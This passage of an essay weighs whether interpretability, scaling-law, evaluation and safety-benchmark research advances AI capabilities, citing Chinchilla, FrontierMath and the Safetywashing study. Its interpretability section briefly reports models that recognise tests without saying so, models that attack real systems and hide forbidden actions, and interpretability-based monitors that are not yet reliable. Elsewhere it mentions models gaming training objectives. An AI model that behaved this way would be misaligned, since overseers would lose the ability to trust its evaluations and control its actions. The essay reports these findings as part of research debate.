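The same year, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked several alignment researchers whether to publish mechanistic interpretability research. Hobbhahn and Chan themselves thought it depended on how much a result helps alignment compared with capabilities, and that researchers should show riskier results to a few trusted people first. In their view, work on interpreting particular networks had caused very few capability gains, with two exceptions. They warned against taking much comfort from this, because a few publications would probably account for most of the good or harm, so publishing five minor results without trouble reveals little about what a major one would do.

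Richard, who chose to be identified only by first name, thought it "really straightforwardly good" to publish almost all interpretability research. Richard considered its spillover into capabilities a very low-priority worry, and so suspected that objectors were following a moral rule against helping capabilities, whatever the consequences. Richard was sceptical of applying new rules of that kind to these complex decisions, and thought people who cared about such rules had bigger matters to consider, such as effective altruists' relationship with AI companies.

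Stephen Casper questioned whether interpretability deserved special attention. Casper argued that any basic research on machine learning could produce a useful insight, and that RLHF was changing the world while much of mechanistic interpretability might never matter to engineers. Casper added that many methods for making a network easier to interpret make it worse at its task. Companies have little commercial reason to adopt such a method, so publishing it may do more good than withholding it. Casper acknowledged exceptions, such as tools for editing a model and some architectures.

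Lucius, another contributor, strongly agreed that researchers should worry, and thought interpretability had not yet advanced capabilities because it was "really bad". Lucius's standard for success was that researchers should understand language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand in C, without the automatic optimisation that normally sets a model's weights. Engineers had found existing architectures mostly by "not-very-educated guesswork", so Lucius expected this much understanding to reveal large improvements they had missed. Researchers would then need ways to work together confidentially, and Lucius wanted them to set these up early, because doing it near the end would take up time when it was most valuable.

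Neel Nanda, who had co-written the induction heads paper, was concerned about direct effects on capabilities like that paper's, but thought tracking indirect effects was too hard to be worthwhile. Nanda expected better interpretability to help both capabilities and alignment, but still considered interpretability research far better on net than most capabilities research.

### Harmless only while it is weak?

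Lucius's position, and Hobbhahn and Chan's guess that usefulness for alignment and usefulness for capabilities rise together, suggest that interpretability is safe to publish but does little for alignment if it can't explain much, and that if it can explain a great deal, it helps alignment but also helps engineers build stronger systems. One commenter described alignment and capabilities as part of a single technology tree and compared this to quantum mechanics, which does not divide neatly into knowledge for reactors and knowledge for bombs.

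The dilemma explains why a good safety record so far proves little, but it isn't enough to justify secrecy. Better methods raise the stakes, but they don't turn a net gain from publishing into a loss if the effects on safety and capabilities grow in proportion. In the earlier example, publishing a finding produced 3 units of safety work and lost one month, for a net gain of 2. If better methods made such findings ten times as useful for both safety and capabilities, publishing would produce 30 units and lose 10 months, for a net gain of 20.

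The argument supports closure only if capabilities gains grow faster than safety gains or arrive earlier. Soares predicted that they would arrive earlier. The commenter with the technology tree gave as a reason that directing a powerful system toward a particular goal is probably harder than building one. For example, if engineers can use a half-finished explanation of a network to make training cheaper, but nobody can reliably detect deception without a nearly complete one, then safety researchers must spend time on each step and gain little until the end.

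The risk of publishing interpretability research depends on the kind of result. Hobbhahn and Chan's post gives an example from work on superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so that each neuron mixes several. A procedure for separating the concepts in one trained model might be fairly safe to publish, but a fundamental insight into how transformers store concepts would be more likely to help someone design a better transformer. Someone could therefore support publishing tools for inspecting models while withholding theories of why some architectures work.

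### Choosing what to study

Nanda and Casper both thought that researchers should consider which projects to work on before considering whether to publish. Nanda reasoned that a project whose results would do net harm if published was probably not worth doing, because the researcher could have spent the time on something that clearly helped alignment. Nanda thought the culture of the young and fast-growing field mattered more. It should reward people for understanding models, but Nanda feared it might come to admire them for raising performance scores. Casper added that people who do work on something risky should not stand to profit from it.

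This is good advice when researchers can see the danger in advance. Someone who plans to use interpretability to speed up training knows where the results will go. The danger was much harder to foresee in the induction heads project, which studied how existing models learn from context. Other people saw how to apply it to more efficient architectures. Even if researchers chose their projects perfectly, some would still finish with a result that was more useful than they expected, and they would have to decide what to do with it.

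Nanda acknowledged that effects on capabilities are hard to foresee. Nanda was also drawn to at least one project with an obvious spillover, using interpretability to improve RLHF. Nanda's reasons were that it might make models easier to steer as well as more capable, and that researchers needed to find out whether it worked. A rule against every project that might help capabilities would have excluded it.

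Much also depends on what researchers would otherwise work on. An academic at the University of Melbourne wrote on LessWrong that department colleagues already published many papers that the forum would count as capabilities work. The academic thought that any who moved to interpretability would probably choose topics useful for both safety and capabilities, but that this would still be better than the status quo. Another commenter was wary of the prestige interpretability could gain this way, because capabilities researchers will most admire the results that help them.

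A company that does both interpretability and capabilities research may use one to advance the other, even if it chooses projects carefully and keeps the results private. Participants disagreed about Anthropic, which one of them described as the biggest publisher of interpretability research at the time. One guessed that its interpretability team was under substantial pressure to help the rest of the company with capabilities, if only because people like to impress their colleagues. Another expected the team to have nearly complete freedom to choose its topics. If the first participant was right, keeping the research private would stop outsiders from reading it, but not the company's own engineers.

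### Interpretability by the end of 2026

Researchers have not reached the complete understanding that worried Lucius and Soares, and two of the leading teams no longer make it their main goal. In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making AGI go well. Nanda's talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, opens with Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell when researchers were testing it.

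Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts work together. It now favours research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's output may miss problems. Another is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

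One method the team uses for this work is a useful test case for the dilemma. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes a way to turn a model's internal activity into text. One copy of the model converts a long list of internal numbers into a written description, and another copy tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the numbers. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic applied the method to it and found cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested without writing this anywhere.

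The method helps auditors without fully explaining the network, which is evidence against the idea that the safety benefits come only at the end of the research. It is also of little use for designing a better network, because it shows what information is present at one moment and not how the network computes with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released the training code and trained versions for popular open models. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this kind on its deployed models, though Lindsey cautions that they are not reliable enough to be the main defence. A developer could also use such tools to find out why a training run went wrong, so they could also advance capabilities.

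#### Training and design

Interpretability research seems more likely to advance capabilities when it becomes part of training. A large 2025 review of the field's open problems covered monitoring and auditing for unsafe behaviour, but it also listed training models better and running them more efficiently as possible applications. Anthropic's interpretability team wants to catch unwanted behaviour during training and predict how training will shape a model's alignment.

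In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) describes a more ambitious plan at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded. Researchers would detect each new piece of structure in the model as it forms during training, use that structure to estimate how likely the model is to fail catastrophically, and then train the model to lower the estimate. They hope to estimate the risk even when testing has found no catastrophic examples.

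Estimating a model's behavior from its structure could, in principle, also help a developer measure and improve the model's skill. But developers can already measure skill easily by giving the model problems and counting the correct answers. Estimating from structure has its greatest advantage with failures too rare to find by testing, so if it worked, it might help safety more than capabilities. It is still only a plan, and several of the methods it needs do not exist yet.

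There is also evidence that capabilities research can help interpretability. Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at the interpretability company Goodfire, re-examined InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that early interpretability researchers had studied closely. They had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Engineers have since devised changes that help deep layers learn, and Cammarata reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that these changes unintentionally make 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. Superposition had been the leading explanation for why the neurons were hard to interpret, but Cammarata now thinks that explanation was wrong for this network.

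Cammarata reports similar results for modern language models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, about 90% of neurons had one main job when each neuron's positive and negative responses were counted separately. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in the model it studied. The new figure depends on what an auditor counts as one job, and Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. But if networks are this legible, researchers could understand far more of them far sooner than Lucius expected, and the question of what to publish would become more urgent.

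*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, contains at least one result that an engineer might want. According to testingthewaters, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. A developer might try to reduce the computation models need by skipping those calculations. This would save less than 92% of the computation, since a model has to do much of the work before anyone can tell which activations are weak. testingthewaters also notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods apply to those companies' unpublished architectures.

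The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The talks are weak evidence of spillover into capabilities, because OpenAI might want the research to make its models safer, more capable, or both.

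On the public evidence, interpretability has helped capabilities a little but has not produced the large advances some people feared. The clearest case is still H3 and the designs that followed it. A company that used interpretability to make a much better model would have commercial reasons to keep quiet about it, so small effects in published work don't rule out larger ones inside companies. Soares's prediction remains untested because it was about what would happen once interpretability succeeded, and researchers still can't explain a leading model from end to end.

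## Scaling laws, forecasts and capability measurements

Measurements are easier to use than interpretability results, which an engineer has to invent a design around. A company can use a graph of how models improve with size to decide what to buy, and everyone else can use it to estimate how soon models could become a concern.

### Two recipes for spending computing power

Until 2020, a developer who wanted to know how good a much larger language model would be mostly had to train it and see. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, offered a way to estimate the answer first. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured each one's loss, which is the natural logarithm of its perplexity, the measure on which Anthropic published its own models' figures in December 2026. If a model has plenty of text and trains for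 long enough, its loss follows a simple formula:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. A model with 1 billion parameters should have a loss of 2.38, or a perplexity of about 10.8. With 10 billion parameters, the loss falls to 1.99 and the perplexity to about 7.3. Each doubling of N cuts the loss by about 5%. Similar formulas held for the amount of text and computing power, while the network's shape, such as its depth or width, had little effect on the loss.

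Training computation is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the budget make the model about five times larger and use only about twice as much text. They noticed that this advice would eventually lead to a contradiction, because the loss predicted from computing power would fall below the lowest loss achievable with so little text. They estimated that this would happen at about a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and expected their laws to fail at or before that size.

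Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute. They attributed the earlier result partly to the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step and normally shrinks over a training run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one learning rate schedule for all their models, so losses measured partway through a run came from models whose learning rate had not yet come down. This made short runs look worse than they needed to be.

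One of DeepMind's fits took this form:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that remains however good the model is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the number of parameters N grows, and the third as the number of training tokens D grows. Most developers had been enlarging their models while leaving D near 300 billion, so they were reducing only the second term.

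DeepMind had trained its model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. It also took much less computation to run because it was a quarter of Gopher's size.

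### What a competitor gained

With the 2020 formulas, a company could train a few small models, extend the trend line and estimate how a far more expensive run would perform before seeking funding for it. The 2022 correction helped even companies with no new money, because they could train a better model on the chips they already had. By DeepMind's estimates, a model of GPT-3's size needed around 4 trillion tokens, more than ten times what OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. This work led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter.

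Competitors would probably have found the general pattern soon without Kaplan and colleagues. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had published power laws for data and model size in 2017, and another paper with similar predictions appeared just after Kaplan and colleagues finished theirs.

The right way to divide a compute budget between model size and training data took longer to find. Of the five large models that Hoffmann and colleagues list for comparison, four were trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens, too few for their size. Their developers included OpenAI, DeepMind, and Microsoft with Nvidia. Well-funded teams made this expensive mistake for about two years, partly because they were following published advice. If DeepMind had kept its correction private, some of them might have continued. This is some evidence against the assumption that a big company will quickly find whatever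 a researcher withholds, although a company that had spotted the mistake privately would have had no reason to announce it.

Publication also let outsiders check DeepMind's work. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly rebuilt the data behind DeepMind's paper and showed that the confidence intervals on one of its three fits were implausibly narrow.

### Why safety researchers wanted the numbers public

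DeepMind's correction was ordinary capabilities research. The 2020 paper is harder to classify because, as one of Anthropic's co-founders has recalled, OpenAI's safety team did the scaling work partly to forecast AI progress. The paper's acknowledgements include Christiano, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, and Ajeya Cotra, who later that year circulated a long forecast of when someone could afford enough computing power to train a world-changing AI. Such a forecast needs some estimate of how much AI systems improve with more computing power. If progress is predictable, governments and safety researchers can also start preparing for a system before anyone has built it.

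The scaling formulas predict loss, not abilities, so they are less helpful for anticipating danger than they first appear. Kaplan and colleagues cautioned that smooth improvement in loss might hide sudden changes in what models can do. A company deciding whether to invest can manage with the general expectation that a bigger model will be better, but someone preparing for danger needs to know when a model will be able to break into computers or deceive its testers. A predicted loss of 1.99 is not enough to work that out. In 2021, when the formulas had been public for more than a year, 73 experienced forecasters predicted on average that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4%. Chinchilla passed that in March 2022.

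People who regret the publication of scaling laws think it brought money and rivals into the field, since an investor can understand a straight line on a graph. There is little evidence that the effect was large. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, before the paper came out, and GPT-3 would have shown the value of size without any formula. But the formula made GPT-3 harder to dismiss as a lucky result, because it placed the model on a trend that anyone with enough money could extend.

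### Gwern's essays

Gwern Branwen, whom some deep learning researchers named as an influence, argued publicly for scaling without having a laboratory. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay, held that GPT-3 had learned to pick up new tasks from a few examples because of its size, that models would keep improving as they grew larger, and that most leading laboratories lacked the conviction to act on this. Gwern took the numbers from public papers. If the essay sped up AI, it did so by persuading people, so removing code or data would not have made it safer.

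The two LessWrong participants who disagreed about Gwern had little evidence beyond what those researchers had said. The more sceptical one asked what a "substantial" influence could mean if a thousand other contributions could equally be called substantial.

Researchers who sincerely credit an essay might have done the same work without it. A team that changed its budget after reading Gwern's essay would be better evidence, but neither participant named one. The timing also counts against a large effect, since OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 and its rivals could see the results. But Gwern complained that those rivals were failing to draw the conclusion from the results. If that was true, stating it for them could have mattered a good deal. Safety researchers also read the essay, and they needed to know just as much as the rivals did that progress might be fast.

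### Christiano's case for sharing measurements

By 2023 the disagreement also covered tests of what finished models can do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), which Christiano co-wrote, argued that developers must be able to identify dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or manipulation. ARC Evals, a team at Christiano's research centre, was testing language model agents, which are programs that use a model to plan and carry out a task in steps. In August 2023 the team described some of its tests of GPT-4 and Claude, but left out the transcripts and the details of the agents.

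Christiano thought the team should eventually share much more, including small improvements in agent design where these were hard to separate from the results. He gave his reasons in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, a post he wrote at the team's request. He argued that developers who underestimate their models will spend too little on security. They may also wrongly believe that a model can't tell a test from the real world, and so trust the results of a test that the model has recognized. He expected governments to respond mainly to evidence of dangerous capabilities. He thought a realistic improvement in public understanding could cut the risk by tens of per cent.

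He accepted that the same information would attract investment and help researchers, but thought the people advancing AI would learn the least from it because they worked with the models every day. He also thought they were already pushing so hard that more enthusiasm would add little. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration.

Part of that guess rests on what Christiano calls an overhang. If companies spend billions on models and only millions on agents, cheap improvements to agents pile up, and somebody may later make them all at once. Making them now leaves fewer to make later. Christiano estimated that speeding AI up by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, and that a day later was worth about twice as much as a day now. On those figures the field breaks even, because it loses one day worth 1 unit and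 later recovers half a day at 2 units per day. If it recovered 0.9 days, it would gain 0.8 units, and if it recovered nothing, it would lose 1 unit. Christiano was sympathetic to estimates across that range. He also noted that the effect can't hold for all AI progress, since speeding everything up by a day brings powerful AI a day closer.

#### Objections

Christiano also argued that better agents were good for safety in themselves, because people could follow their steps, and that agents might become as useful as people before they seriously gamed their objectives. A commenter on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* still favoured sharing but rejected this part, expecting developers to rely more on reinforcement learning over whole tasks, which rewards the outcome and gives a model no particular reason to work in steps that people can follow. The commenter's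 prediction was better, since such training is now standard and Christiano's warning in Toronto was about models that learn to game it.

One possible example of harm is AutoGPT, an early program that let GPT-4 pursue a goal on its own. A forum commenter suggested that reading about ARC Evals' tests in OpenAI's report on the model might have inspired its makers. The commenter guessed that this had made no more than a few weeks' difference, since many others were building similar things. Christiano likewise thought several people had developed such tools independently. He gave the example of chain of thought, the technique of having a model reason in writing before it answers, which several users discovered separately within two months of GPT-3's release.

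Christiano believed that most safety researchers supported sharing. In September 2023 a grantmaker who wanted to fund better capability measurements checked this by asking 47 senior people who worked on catastrophic AI risk. Thirty replied: 25 thought the funding would do more good than harm or leaned that way, one leaned the other way and four had no idea. The survey may understate the opposition because the grantmaker chose whom to ask and the survey was not anonymous, but the grantmaker meant to include the more pessimistic groups, such as MIRI.

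Soares agreed that people needed to know what models could do, but feared that evaluations would miss the real dangers and make everyone feel safer. He also saw no workable plan for what to do once a test found something dangerous, and would have preferred immediate hard limits on capabilities. The outline of a plan appeared the following year, when 16 companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. Under such commitments, a developer takes particular precautions once a model reaches a particular level of capability. Open Philanthropy gives this as a reason to fund better tests, since a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. Soares's worry about false reassurance still applies, because the commitments let a company carry on if its model passes a poor test.

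### Who paid for FrontierMath

A test can also help a developer directly. In November 2024 Epoch AI, which studies where AI is heading so that others can prepare, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard original problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The best models solved fewer than 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%. Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark until around then.

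Many of the mathematicians had not known about the arrangement. After a LessWrong post drew attention to it in January 2025, Epoch explained that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that it should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI owned 300 of the problems and had the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was holding back for independent tests. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

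No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke that promise, but it could benefit without doing so. A company choosing between two training methods needs problems hard enough to show which is better, and by late 2024 OpenAI's models were scoring near the top on many older tests. OpenAI also got a striking score to announce. The version of o3 released in April 2025 solved only about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it, though both the model and the set of problems had changed since December.

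The benchmark may have given OpenAI nothing it couldn't have bought by hiring mathematicians itself. But some contributors trusted Epoch and might have turned OpenAI down. In April 2025, Besiroglu and two colleagues left Epoch to found Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces in which AI systems can learn to do people's jobs. People who have spent years measuring what AI can't yet do are well placed to help make it able to do those things.

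### Speculating about what AI still lacks

Forecasters face the same problem when they explain why powerful AI might be further off than people think. One LessWrong user worried that any list of missing abilities clear enough to convince readers could also serve as a research plan. Keeping quiet also had drawbacks, since people who wrongly believed that AGI was imminent might suffer needless distress, stop saving money or abandon slower kinds of alignment research. *AGI in sight*, a 2023 post arguing that no major obstacles remained, asked readers who disagreed to say so in the comments, "but please do not state what those obstacles are". Such comments are of little use to readers, who can't check an unnamed obstacle.

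Other users thought the danger was small. One argued that researchers tend to be committed to their own ideas and hard to redirect, and that often everyone already knows what the obstacle is but nobody knows how to remove it. Another became sure, after talking to people at DeepMind, OpenAI and universities, that plenty of ideas for improving AI were already circulating, so an outsider's suggestion would probably not be new to them.

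Cameron D. (2026), in *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe*, argues against a stronger version of this view. It holds that company researchers have already thought about capabilities more deeply than safety-minded outsiders, so outsiders' arguments are never new to them and discussing capabilities in public can't speed AI up. Cameron D. used to accept this reasoning but now objects that some questions have a high "surface area", meaning that they are complex, touch many other fields and allow many plausible lines of attack. For example, economists had long studied choice before psychologists' prospect theory changed how they thought about it. If making AI more capable is a question of this kind, an outsider may see something that experts have missed, even if the experts know far more. Cameron D. is unsure what, if anything, should follow from this.

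The objection shows that "never" is too strong. The Chinchilla episode also shows that several expert teams can overlook something fairly simple, though it took another expert team and hundreds of training runs to establish what they had missed. An outsider could have suspected the mistake from the contradiction that Kaplan and colleagues reported, but could hardly have proved it.

Cameron D.'s point weakens the case for publishing ideas more than it weakens Christiano's case for publishing measurements. A company can test its own model at any time, so an outsider's results will seldom surprise it much, whereas a new idea might. Another LessWrong user similarly argued that someone who posts a speculation because it is probably wrong, or because nobody will act on it, has little reason to post it. The same user expected that companies would soon have language models search the whole internet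 for overlooked ideas, and that these models might find even an obscure post. Claude Fable 5's trouble with the SDPO paper suggests that, for now, a model might not be able to make much use of such a post.

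## Measuring whether safety research advances capabilities

Most estimates of spillover are guesses, including Christiano's few days and the 10% for publication norms. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) asked safety researchers to measure it instead. They note that a smarter model may make fewer careless mistakes but can do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it. A method that makes a model safer only by making it smarter may therefore not reduce the total risk.

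Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to show that a method improves safety by more than ordinary progress would have, and preferably to leave general capabilities unchanged. One objection is that safety researchers need more powerful models to study. They reply that many neglected safety problems don't require such models, and that the rest of the field will build them anyway.

### Scoring a model before and after

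To run the check, a researcher measures how much the method changes a safety score, then how much it changes a general capabilities score, such as accuracy on ImageNet. Hendrycks and Mazeika's worked example is anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike those it trained on. The usual score is the chance that the model rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing gets 50%. More accurate image models tend to score higher even when nobody has tried to improve their anomaly detection. But if that trend continued to perfect accuracy, the detection score would reach only about 88%, so further progress needs methods aimed at detection itself.

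Suppose detection normally improves by half a point for each point of accuracy gained. If a method raises accuracy by 4 points and detection by 3, only 1 point of the detection gain is beyond the trend, since the accuracy gain would normally bring the other 2. If the method raises detection by 3 points without changing accuracy, all 3 are beyond the trend.

Hendrycks and Mazeika expected training on people's preferences about everyday tasks to do badly on such a check, because users prefer smarter models. They also divided truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (having confidence that matches how often one is right) and honesty. They advised safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty, because accuracy is plainly a capability.

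They also wrote a questionnaire for researchers to attach to their papers. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and controlling what happens inside models, includes a completed copy. It says the work improves safety more than capabilities because it "mainly improves transparency and control". It also says the work might hasten danger by making people worry less about deceptive AI and race harder. These answers are reasonable, but they are the researchers' opinions of their own work rather than measurements.

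### The "Safetywashing" study

The check is unreliable if the safety benchmark mostly measures general capability, because a company can then train a bigger model and call the result a safety advance. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named this practice in *Safetywashing* and looked for benchmarks that allow it. Hendrycks suggested the study and co-authored it.

They first gave each model a capabilities score. They collected results on 12 benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, for 27 base models and 26 chat models, and rescaled each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 results that varied most from model to model, and this sum became the score. It captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models and 78% among the base models. Mixtral 8x22B scored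 4.85, for example, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order. For the 21 chat models whose training computation they could find or estimate, they also compared the safety rankings with a ranking by computation. For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. They called any correlation below 40% low.

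| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, for research on supervising AI | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| ANLI | Resisting sentences chosen to fool models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
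| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, for research on supervising AI | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts people wrote to get round safeguards | −31.4% | −15.2% |
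| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

Higher scores always mean greater safety, so the negative figures mean that more capable models did worse. Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capabilities, and Ren and colleagues found that verbal arguments were a poor guide to which ones would. For example, ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI are both labelled "machine ethics" benchmarks, but their scores correlate with capabilities in opposite directions.

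Calibration shows how much can depend on the choice of formula. Researchers often use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and what turns out to be true. For a model's confidence in its chosen answer, it breaks into two parts:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *c*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *c* is the model's confidence and *p* is how often it is right at that confidence. Only the first part measures calibration. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. But their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, and lower is better. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the square root of the first part alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

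The argument is less convincing for GPQA and QuALITY. Researchers use questions from these benchmarks to test whether a person can supervise a model that knows more than they do. The result that matters for safety is how much a method of supervision helps the person, not how many questions the model can answer. Researchers could compare methods while keeping the model fixed. Ren and colleagues accept that a rule like this could work in principle, but think researchers abandon such rules once a benchmark becomes popular.

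### Repeating the test on newer models

The models in that study are now more than two years old. The largest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. The main analysis excluded eight benchmarks whose scores barely differed between models or depended too much on formatting. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capabilities benchmarks than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was negative, so more capable models did worse. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

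One of their examples is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model might answer "John" because of prejudice or poor reasoning. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more with their reasoning scores than with their scores on other bias tests. Companies often report BBQ as their only measure of bias.

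Other recent results cast doubt on using a single "safety score". *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyses 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and finds three separate abilities. One ability explains 47% of the variation, and three explain 77%. Desai and colleagues found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A before-and-after check that measured only one of these refusal rates could therefore miss a worsening in the other.

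Sample size also matters. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied models acting as agents and measured capability by MMLU and GPQA. Across 21 models, the more capable ones were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44. When the sample was expanded to 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16, though the change could have been due to chance. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared across 18.

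Ren and colleagues tested only 26 chat models, so chance could also have affected their correlations considerably. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 33% across 26 unrelated models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −6% to 64%. Many of the models were related, which widens the range. Chance probably doesn't explain the very high correlations, but it could move a correlation across the line between "low" and "moderate".

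*PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety, which it measures by how rarely models use dangerous tools when given the chance. It takes its capability scores from Chatbot Arena, which Ren and colleagues had tested as a measure of *alignment*. Wang and colleagues likewise used GPQA to measure capability rather than safety. These choices support Ren and colleagues' view that both benchmarks reflect capability, and they show how easily the same benchmark can be treated as a safety measure in one study and a capability measure in another.

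Some researchers already consider this when choosing tests. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used Ren and colleagues' code and data to select "safetywashing-proof" benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks had little relation to one another, except for three jailbreak tests.

### From a test score to an effect on the field

These correlations cannot show whether publishing a particular paper sped up anyone's capabilities work, because they compare finished models that differ in size, data, training and developer. TruthfulQA scores would rise with capability even if no developer had read a paper on truthfulness, because better models know more.

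A before-and-after test of one method comes closer, since it shows whether the method *could* raise capabilities, though not whether anyone will use it. The test can also miss an explanation that helps capabilities without changing the model being explained. Anthropic's induction heads paper introduced no new training method, so there was little to test before and after. The paper would have easily passed Hendrycks and Mazeika's check, but the designers of H3 and Hyena used it.

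One way to look for such effects would be to trace citations. Someone could collect every paper that cites a set of safety papers and pick out those that report a cheaper or more capable model. They would then have to read each one to check whether it used the safety work, because researchers sometimes cite papers out of courtesy. The count would still miss companies that use a result without publishing anything. No such count seems to exist for safety research as a whole.

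The limited evidence consists mostly of examples. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, credits the study of attention mechanisms with "numerous fundamental improvements". The topics it mentions include unusually large internal values and "attention sinks", tokens that absorb attention without carrying much meaning. Its examples are good evidence that understanding a model can help people improve it, but weaker evidence that safety researchers' papers did so, because the essay counts informal analysis and experiment as interpretability.

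Adoption in training would be more telling than citation. Developers' technical reports sometimes name the methods they used, and occasionally the ones they dropped, as DeepSeek did with step-by-step supervision. A developer could also train two models, one with the method and one without, and work out how much computation it saved. If a method saves a fraction *s* of the computation needed for a given performance, and the computation available to developers grows *g*-fold a year, universal adoption brings that performance forward by

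ln(1 / (1 − *s*)) / ln *g* years.

With a saving of 20% and computation tripling every year, this comes to about two and a half months. Publication could have advanced capabilities by at most that much, since developers might have found the same saving anyway. Several papers may also have contributed to a method, in which case each would account for only part of the time.

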